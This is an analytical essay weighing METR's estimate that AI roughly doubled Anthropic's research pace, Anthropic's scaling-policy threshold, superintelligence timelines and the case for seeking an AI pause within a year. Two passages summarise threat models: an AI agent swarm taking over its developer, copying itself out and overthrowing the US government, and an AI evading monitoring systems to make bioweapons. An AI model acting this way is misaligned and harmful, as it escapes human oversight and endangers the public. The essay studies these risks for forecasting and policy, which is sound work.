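Mowshowitz infers that METR published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That is probably true of the claim that progress has sped up, but less clear for the claim about AI's share of the speedup. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. dprkay also highlighted a quotation from an Anthropic researcher who favoured a factor other than AI, whose name Anthropic had redacted. At least some of the missing material therefore counts against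 AI as the main cause.

There are still reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it criticized the redactions even though it noted that companies could deny it access in future for doing so. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to have biased them toward finding it. But all of their internal evidence came from Anthropic, and no second team has examined it.

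### Anthropic's risk report and its own threshold

Anthropic had published its own assessment in August. Benzinga (2026) reported Anthropic's position that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating.

METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

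In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but Anthropic did not tell readers how close that estimate was to the threshold.

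In May, METR (2026) had already found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

The factor of 2 matters because it appears in a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models. The version in force since July defines this threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress", with two conditions, which Cotra summarizes. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI automation of research must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in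 compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this definition, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report and the policy's wording that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public evidence does not settle the matter. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, with an interval that extends well to either side. The policy also uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, whereas METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. The condition about causes is easier to meet, since AI need only be a plausible explanation. The word "expect" also supports her reading, because a company that foresees doubled progress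 from its next models could meet the definition before it measures any. Anthropic is therefore very near its threshold, and quite possibly over it.

### The present pace

The most defensible conclusion is that in the year to October 2026 Anthropic improved its models on gradable tasks at roughly one and a half to two times its earlier pace. Two is a reasonable central estimate for someone who trusts METR's reading of the redacted evidence, while someone who relies only on what METR published has good reason to choose a number closer to one and a half.

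Much less is known about other companies. METR studied only Anthropic, and its figure of 1.4 for all developers is an average, so individual developers could differ widely from it. OpenAI has reported that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since its data series began in January 2025, but its compute had also grown significantly.

METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they were seeing "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

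## From a doubled pace to superintelligence by early 2028

When Jurkovic posted his essay, his median date for superintelligence was about 14 months away. At a constant doubled pace, AI would make as much progress in those 14 months as it used to make in 28. For his date to hold, either that much progress must be enough to reach superintelligence, or the pace must rise well beyond double. The arguments for his date mostly rely on a rising pace.

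### The comparison with AI 2027

Jurkovic takes his extrapolation from Ryan Greenblatt, who compared METR's estimate with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. METR's estimate was for October 2026, and Greenblatt wrote that the scenario reaches the same speedup around March 2027, so by this measure the world was about five months ahead. Lifland and colleagues also arrived at five months. They took METR's report to imply that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, and checked when the scenario reaches that speed.

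If the world stayed five months ahead of the scenario, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2027. Jurkovic's median is at least six months later, so he evidently doesn't treat the scenario as a timetable.

He has good reason not to, because the comparison uses only one quantity and others are behind schedule. The AI Futures Project estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave an estimate of 70–90% in August.

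The speedup also seems to have come at a different stage. In the scenario, the takeoff starts once AI can do all the coding. METR understood that AI at Anthropic could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Perhaps AI will speed up research far more once it can. Or perhaps a given speedup comes earlier in the process than it does in the scenario, and more work remains than the comparison suggests.

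METR's result surprised most of the people who now extrapolate from it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either the forecasts were badly wrong or the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but reached no firm conclusion about where it had gone wrong.

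### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra estimated that a doubled pace might require Anthropic's researchers to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. By default, she expects better models to speed them up further, so that each generation of models arrives sooner than the last. If the acceleration compounds this way, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She published this on 6 November 2026, so her extrapolation reaches superintelligence slightly before Jurkovic's median.

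The result depends on her earlier assumptions about how labour and computing power combine, and on a new assumption that AI's help keeps growing. She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower. She also calls the extrapolation "naive", and the date it gives assumes that nothing interrupts the trend.

Cotra's argument also contains a reason for doubt. Before AI helped much, companies made up for the shrinking supply of easy ideas by hiring people and adding compute at a fairly steady rate. At a doubled pace, that supply shrinks faster, but the human workforce grows no faster, so AI's help must keep increasing just to hold the pace at double. If AI's help stayed at ten times, progress would gradually slow toward its old rate. For the pace to rise, AI's help has to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

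### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how much depends on this. It is an illustration and not anybody's forecast. Let *s* be today's acceleration factor, and let *P* be the progress still needed for superintelligence, measured in years at the old pace. Let *d* be the amount of progress, also in old-pace years, that makes research twice as fast again. After *x* old-pace years of further progress, the speed is *s* × 2^(x/d). Dividing each small step of progress by the speed at that point, and adding up the steps from 0 to *P*, gives

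time needed = (d / (s ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−P/d))

Suppose that superintelligence is six years away at the old pace of AI progress, and that the pace doubles with every two years' worth of that progress. If AI is now progressing at twice the old pace, the first two years' worth takes almost nine months, the next two a little over four months, and the last two about two months, for a total of 1.26 years. METR's lower figure, which includes other developers' models, is 1.4 times the old pace, and starting there gives a total of 1.80 years. With no further acceleration, the totals would be 3 and 4.3 years.

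The values *P* = 6 and *d* = 2 are arbitrary. The table shows the years needed for other values, assuming the current speed is twice the old pace.

| Old-pace years still needed (*P*) | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 4 | No further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 1.26 | 1.87 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 1.42 | 2.52 | 6 |

Jurkovic's median allows about 1.17 years. For his date to hold, superintelligence can be at most about 4.8 old-pace years away if *d* is 2, or 3 if *d* is 4. If *d* is 2 but AI is currently progressing at only 1.4 times its old pace, the limit is 2.4. People who agree completely about METR's report can therefore disagree by years about when superintelligence will arrive. As Mowshowitz notes, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

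When *d* is small, the distance hardly matters. With *d* = 2, doubling the distance from six years to twelve adds only about two months, and the model implies that any amount of progress would fit into about 17 months. No real research programme could do this, because experiments and training runs take time. The model is therefore least reliable in the final stretch, where its results are most dramatic.

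### How quickly does progress speed itself up?

Nobody has measured *P*, because there is no agreed scale for the distance to superintelligence. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods gives a rough minimum. They extrapolated the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, without assuming any further acceleration. They projected a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027, a little over two old-pace years from now. On this estimate, superintelligence is at least that far away, and how much further depends on what a superhuman researcher would still lack.

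Recent history gives some information about *d*. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. If both figures were right and the simple model held, *d* would be about 1.4, which is faster than in the example. But if the May figure was 1.4, *d* would be about 2.7. Nobody knows the May figure well enough to choose between these two estimates.

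Diminishing returns raise *d* because, as the remaining problems get harder, more of AI's added help goes into offsetting that difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy. It concludes that the software has probably improved faster than the effort has grown. If so, AI that could do all the research might build dramatically better AI within months, even without more computing power.

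The proxy is the weak point because researchers' compute also grew during those years, so some of the improvement credited to them in the comparison may be due to their hardware. Forethought treats fixed compute as one of two major obstacles to such an explosion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that compute for experiments was about as important to Anthropic's acceleration as AI's help. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to let them run more experiments. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help.

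Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. This total does not show how much went to experiments or whether their share grew. But if part of the faster pace came from buying more chips, that part feeds back on itself much more weakly than AI's own contribution, and *d* should be higher.

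Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as the compounding argument requires. He had earlier used a figure of seven times. On the usual assumption that extra people are worth less than extra speed, making each researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers. He calculated that, if the figure were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. In a survey OpenAI ran for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speedup of about 1.3 times for the researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

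The survey result is weaker evidence against a large speedup than it looks, because the answers measure only what newer models add to GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. The answers also come from OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is large, and anyone who believes the higher number should be able to explain why researchers would trade so little for their AI.

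Training time also limits the pace of progress. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to reflect that a better method helps only after a company has trained a new system with it, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the worked example, the last two years of progress take about two months. That may be too short to find the improvements, train a system with them and start using it.

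### What other forecasters expect

People often quote forecasts for different milestones as if they were rival answers to one question. All the forecasts below are from 2026.

| Forecaster | Month | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
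| Brendan Halstead | August | Automated coder | Median January 2029 |
| Eli Lifland | August | Automated coder | Median January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
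| Nikola Jurkovic | November | Superintelligence | Median early 2028, perhaps |
| Paul Christiano | November | AI takeover | Plausible within 6–12 months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | AI matching the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

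In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project brought their forecasts forward, mainly because AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected. By August they had added two methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that this speedup was then 2 times and that the amount above 1 doubled every five months. At that rate, it would reach 20 times, his estimate of the speedup from an automated coder, in May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging.

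Less than three months later, METR's report overturned these forecasts. In August, Lifland had thought there was a 50% chance that even an automated coder would arrive by January 2030. By November, he thought the much more capable superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027. METR's report was the biggest reason he changed his forecast.

Most of the methods in the November update by Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The latest date comes from extrapolating employees' own reports of their speedup. The earliest, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the group's model that reach a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the forecast later. In a toy model by Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

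Jurkovic's date is close to the views of the group's more confident members. Beating top experts is a lower bar than superintelligence, so someone who gives AI only a 35% chance of doing that before 2028 can give superintelligence at most a 35% chance by then. The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests, because nearly all of them are extrapolating from the same report. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Jurkovic relies on Greenblatt too.

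Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who formerly led AI safety at a US government institute, forecasts an event rather than a level of ability. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes the scenario Christiano described to Patel, in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that made it, copies itself outside the company and then overthrows the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was highly uncertain. An event can be plausible within a year and still be much less likely than not, so he is not necessarily forecasting an earlier date than Jurkovic.

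Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had predicted earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he shortened his forecast, which is still two years later than Jurkovic's.

Erdil is the most sceptical forecaster in the table, but his timeline has shortened too. *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, puts the median time until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs at 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. If "full automation" means something similar to that threshold, Erdil's median is now about 14 years away. He still disagrees with Jurkovic by more than a decade, but he gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is high enough to take seriously in planning.

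### Evidence on bottlenecks

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers can't examine it.

A bottleneck can be severe even if AI is excellent at most of the work. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and the rest on work that AI cannot speed up. If research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double their output. In the comments on Kwa's post, a reader applied this reasoning to the amount of code Anthropic produces, which has risen eightfold. That is well above the twofold limit, so either AI is speeding up other work too or much of the extra code is worth little. Another comment described the second possibility, in which people test more product ideas but find good ones about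 as often as before.

OpenAI's reports are consistent with useful but incomplete automation. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Agents that fail at more than half of these shorter tasks still need plenty of supervision, even if they can complete some that take days.

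OpenAI also expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, a later milestone, is about the same.

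The most important open question is probably whether AI can supply judgement as well as labour. In the model runs that Lifland and colleagues matched to METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically equalled that of a median researcher. That result follows from the speedup they put into the model, so it is not a test of AI's research taste.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. METR's headline figure comes from Anthropic's version of that index, so it may not track the kind of work Epoch tested. But a model that misses this standard can still speed up the people who use it, so the result is better evidence against full automation today than against a doubled pace.

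Google DeepMind is the main counterexample among the companies. In October, it reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed one Gemini 4 model's unusually good score to more compute and investment. Tadepalli finds DeepMind's results closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic, but notes that DeepMind's public models have nonetheless caught up. If AI assistance now determined which company leads, a company with little acceleration should be falling behind.

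In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the phrase loosely for any use of AI in building AI. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. It is good evidence that AI progress does not automatically speed up when AI writes most of a company's code, though it does not show that Anthropic's experience is unreal.

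Even complete automation of AI research might not lead straight to superintelligence. Tadepalli considers the length of the gap between the two to be the real disagreement between people with short and long timelines. Those who expect a long gap think AI will still lack data from fields outside AI research, where results can be slow to collect and hard to grade. A system could be superb at designing neural networks but mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. METR's report covers only AI research, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about the gap. Mowshowitz expects the gap to be short because a superhuman researcher could build a more general successor. That depends on whether better methods can make up for missing experience of the world, which nobody can test yet because no such researcher exists.

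### Which way have forecasters erred?

Todd's scoring of past forecasts is a good argument against discounting Jurkovic's date just because it sounds extreme. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, and AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

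Cotra made a similar mistake with very recent data. In January 2026, she guessed that the 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By early March, one model had already reached an estimated 12 hours.

In early 2025, Todd did not know whether a recent speedup in progress would last or give way to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed fast, and he blames much of his error on that choice. Anyone who now assumes that Anthropic's pace will fall back is making a similar bet. But the earlier acceleration had a different source. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of it on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. A new kind of training can keep progress on a faster trend for a while without starting a loop that keeps making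 the trend steeper.

The errors also varied by question and forecaster. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd estimates that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months typically took between six and 18. *AI 2027* was also too fast overall. Jurkovic has more in common with these optimists than with the superforecasters, and several of his own predictions for 2025 were too early. Todd's scores all cover the same 18 months of unusually fast progress, so they are much weaker evidence than a long record of independent tests would be.

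Stretching Jurkovic's 14 months by as much as reality has lagged behind *AI 2027* puts superintelligence between about March and July 2028. Stretching them as Todd suggests for company leaders gives a range from January 2028 to the spring of 2030. Neither adjustment is a proper forecast, and neither allows for a long gap between superhuman AI researchers and superintelligence. But they suggest treating early 2028 as an early estimate that could well be right, rather than as the middle of the range.

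## Why the essay wants action within 6 to 12 months

A slowdown gives people more time to find out what their AI systems are doing, repair them and agree on rules, but only while people still run the research. Once AI does most of the work of building its successors, people understand less of what is going on, and each month brings more change than the last. Jurkovic expects AI to reach that stage in 2027, so he wants the slowdown to start by then.

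The growth model from the worked example makes the deadline more concrete. It assumes that AI has six years of progress to go at the old pace, and that the pace doubles with every two of those years covered. After six months, AI has covered about 1.2 of the six years. After twelve months, it has covered 3.4 and is moving at 6.5 times the old pace, so the remaining 2.6 take only about three more months. A slowdown that starts in month 6 therefore comes while most of the progress is still ahead, whereas by month 15 AI has made almost all of it.

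If AI progress stayed at double speed rather than accelerating further, twelve months would bring only two of the six years' worth of progress, and a slowdown could begin later. The short deadline therefore depends on that acceleration, which is the least certain part of the forecast.

Even a modest slowdown would also push back the deadline by postponing the date when AI takes over the research, which would leave more time to win a larger slowdown. And if superintelligence is further away than Jurkovic thinks, a pause won in 2029 could still work.

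### What else has to be true

The forecast alone doesn't justify the deadline. The leading company also has to be at risk of failing to solve alignment in time. Decker, an economics blogger, doubts that the danger is so near. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. The threat he takes seriously is an AI that evades the AI systems monitoring it for long enough to make biological weapons, or to convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. He thinks companies can reduce this risk by monitoring more during training and by delaying when a situation looks risky. (Mechanize, a startup that works on automating jobs, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of it.)

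It is hard to be sure about a period as long as three years. Decker published his post three days before METR's report, which led several careful forecasters to shift their forecasts by a year or more. Jurkovic's argument also doesn't depend on failure being likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leading company goes through an intelligence explosion without solving alignment, and that a slowdown within a year is necessary in half of those cases. Then there is a 15% chance that one is necessary. That would justify a lot of effort, provided the effort has some chance of working.

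The argument for acting soon also requires that waiting would make a pause harder or less useful. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* gives two reasons to expect this. First, AI that can speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, and it will probably help capabilities more because they are easier to measure and AI tends to be best at measurable tasks. Second, secret research would become harder to detect. Inspectors know roughly whom to look for if AI research takes a team of PhDs, but they may never find one person working in a garage with the latest model.

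On the other hand, waiting could make people more willing to act. Jurkovic expects it to get easier to convince people that superintelligence matters, and he expects sudden waves of pressure on the companies after serious incidents. He thinks these waves could do harm or good depending on what people ask for, and that a few people with a concrete proposal could have enormous influence for days or weeks. This is a better reason to have a proposal ready early than to stop early, since the best chance of getting a pause might come after a future incident.

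Finally, the pause has to give researchers time they can use. *Stop AI Now* argues that a pause in the US alone would be temporary. It might last months, or a few years with luck, depending on how hard China is racing, how far behind it is and how much it relies on copying American companies. Nobody can count on solving alignment in that time, because nobody knows exactly what solving it requires. Some critics of a pause also argue that alignment researchers need new models to learn from. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose system to study, and much of their work was theoretical.

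The point about new models was stronger then than it is now, because a pause today would leave researchers with existing models that are much more capable than GPT-3. The problem of expiry is harder to answer. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano wants a pause to last until alignment and security are much improved. But a country cannot keep its own pause going until then unless its rivals stop too. Jurkovic has put the chance of a sane global agreement above 20%. A pause in one country would be far more useful if it led to such an agreement than if it expired without one.

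### Saving a pause or practising for one

Some people want to save a pause for the last minute. They want careful developers to stay ahead by pushing the frontier, then give up their lead to work on safety. Decker also wants the leading companies to keep their lead, because a company with rivals close behind can't take on the burden of extra monitoring and delays. He expects that if the leaders stopped now, trailing companies would catch up and companies would then choose riskier strategies.

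Jurkovic holds the opposite view, that most forms of pausing and pacing get easier with precedent. He wrote a post called "We urgently need to practice before we can pause". In his comments, he urges companies to set up systems now that let them take useful steps and verify them to each other and to the rest of the world. He thinks that before a takeoff starts, people have to try out whatever they want to use during it, and that there is little time left for repeated attempts.

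Each view applies to a different kind of action. A company that halts alone for six months uses up its lead and may never regain it. A one-week halt to test whether outsiders can confirm that training has stopped sets the company back very little. The test might show that the inspectors were watching the wrong computers, which is much better to learn in a trial than in an emergency. Like a fire drill, it doesn't make it harder to act later. So Jurkovic is right about checks and procedures, but a company that stops alone for a long time still loses its lead, even if the stop is good practice.

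Saving the pause for the last moment also requires someone to recognize that moment. In the growth model, a company that pauses a month too late today allows as much progress as two months at the old pace, and a year from now the same delay would allow about six and a half months' worth. Decision-makers would also rely on tests that have to keep up with rapidly changing models. They would probably do better to stop somewhat too early.

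Practice can backfire, though. If companies pause publicly and nothing visible comes of it, opponents can cite that pause to argue against the next one. Small trials should therefore have a stated purpose that people can check, such as confirming that a training run has stopped.

### The risk of stopping too much

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people around her greatly exaggerate the downside of stopping too early. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little. She adds that badly designed rules very often just slow things down, which makes them a form of overregulation too.

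Grace also thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because later generations would not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who fear such a long halt to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous either, which matters for Jurkovic's plan because public pressure could help a campaign.

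Some historical examples point the other way. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to phase out nuclear power. In the US, building a nuclear plant remained legal, but capacity has been almost flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, describes an economic way for a pause to become permanent. On this account, two forces drive AI forward. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, works slowly, while growing investment works quickly but depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not come back, and only Moore's law would be left. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than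 accepting even a moderate existential risk.

These reasons suggest a long delay, but they don't show that it would be permanent. Germany and the US could live without new nuclear plants because they had other sources of electricity, but nothing else would do what people hope superintelligence will do. Even without an investment boom, better chips would keep making AI cheaper to develop. As the pause advocate Elmore wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, humanity will very likely make AGI eventually unless another catastrophe sets civilization back.

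The dispute with wolajacy depends partly on how much a pause would lower the chance of extinction and how much it would raise the chance of never building superintelligence. Even if those two outcomes were equally bad, a pause would be worthwhile, leaving aside the harm from delay, if it lowered the first chance by more than it raised the second. If a pause cut extinction risk by 5 percentage points and created a 1% risk of stopping forever, Grace would be right by a wide margin. A long delay would also do harm, such as the deaths of people whom better medicine could have saved, but this harm is small compared with extinction for anyone who cares about future generations.

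Grace's argument is weaker when a rule does more than slow everyone down. A pause that stopped only the most careful company could leave less careful ones ahead. Her comparison doesn't address this risk, which is more serious than the risk of stopping too much.

### Should most nontechnical people switch?

Even someone who accepts the deadline might have better things to do than campaign for a pause. Consider a person who can choose between a project that pays off in nine months and a larger one that needs three years. The short project does one unit of good. The long one does three units, but none at all if superintelligence arrives first. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives after the nine months but before the three years are over. The long project is then worth 3 × (1 − *p*) on average, so the choice flips at *p* = 2/3. If the long project does *k* times as much good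 as the short one, the choice flips at

*p* = 1 − 1/*k*

Jurkovic's median implies that he thinks superintelligence has more than a 50% chance of arriving within three years if nobody slows it down. If he put the chance at 75%, he should prefer the short project unless the long one was more than four times as valuable. The chance that the long project finishes too late may be higher still, because he thinks people could lose most of their influence when AI takes over AI research, some time before superintelligence.

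Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, would make much more room for projects that take years to pay off, such as writing books, founding organisations, training students and climbing the ranks of a government. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A book takes about five years from planning to readers acting on it, and he sees only about a 1 in 5 chance that such AI comes sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines.

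Ord wrote this in March, before METR's report, and his distribution already included a real chance of very early arrival. Someone who has become much more confident in short timelines since then should discount slow projects more than he did. But his advice to plan for the whole distribution is still good, because plans for 2030 still have value even if the median is early 2028.

So far, the example treats a unit of good as equally valuable whenever superintelligence arrives. In a reply to Ord's post, a commenter who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt argues that most people should focus on short timelines, despite giving full automation of AI research only about a 25% chance within two and a half years. The commenter's reasons are that early arrival is more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for it, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like the present one. The commenter also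 expects work aimed at short timelines to be useful in longer ones more often than work aimed at longer timelines is useful in short ones.

The table's middle column assumes that the short project does twice as much good if superintelligence arrives early, and the last column assumes it does a third less. The next subsection gives a reason for the lower figure.

| Long project's value relative to the short one | Flip point if early work counts the same | If it counts double | If it counts a third less |
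|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 20% | 43% |
| 2 times | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| 3 times | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 times | 80% | 67% | 86% |
| 10 times | 90% | 82% | 93% |

These figures are correct only if the short project still does its one unit of good when superintelligence comes late. If the short project is useless in that case, the flip point for a project three times as valuable rises from 67% to 75%.

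The values also include the chance of failure, which matters a great deal for a political campaign. Suppose that a three-year training programme and a campaign for a pause would do equal good if they succeeded, but the programme has a 20% chance of success and the campaign 2%. The programme is then ten times as valuable before any discount for timelines, and the campaign is the better choice only if short timelines are more than 90% likely. Jurkovic's claim that most nontechnical people should switch therefore depends on the campaigns having reasonable odds of success, as well as finishing in time.

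Whether to switch should depend on how much time a project still needs, not how much has already been spent. Someone two years into a three-year project may have something to show within Jurkovic's deadline, so they have much less reason to switch than someone just starting. Good candidates for a switch are people whose work will take more than another year and who could help a campaign almost immediately. Jurkovic makes some allowance for this in a comment about one type of work. He wrote that it seemed very valuable if it would produce results very soon, but that he had imagined much of it as too slow or not aimed at the central issues.

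Some research also keeps its value if it is left unfinished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that AI systems could take up an incomplete research agenda. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. A half-written plan for governing AI might be useful in the same way, though a half-trained cohort of civil servants probably would not be.

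### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains why early work might count for less. The research note compares how much good a given effort would do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. To estimate how good it would be, the two authors each multiplied four probabilities: that a group of fewer than 20 people doesn't end up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that people with good enough values have power, and that they avoid locking in bad values or failing to bargain with others. One author got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (The first author's own probabilities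 for 2045 multiply to 0.16, a slip that doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.)

The 2035 future scores higher than the 2027 one mainly because a sudden takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The score falls by 2045 because authoritarian countries, especially China, would probably have more influence. On these numbers, saving the 2035 future is worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as saving the 2027 one. By the higher estimate, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.5 points in 2027.

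Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition and should focus on short timelines. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because organisations can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. People who want to make the future better in other ways, such as by preventing AI-enabled coups, probably have the most leverage if AI research takes more than ten years to automate.

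This supports Jurkovic's advice for some but not most nontechnical people. A former congressional staffer who knows AI policy well could start lobbying next week, while a recent graduate might spend half the available year learning how a bill becomes law. Like Jurkovic, Forethought also considers some work much less valuable on a 2027 timeline, such as outreach to students and support for candidates for junior offices.

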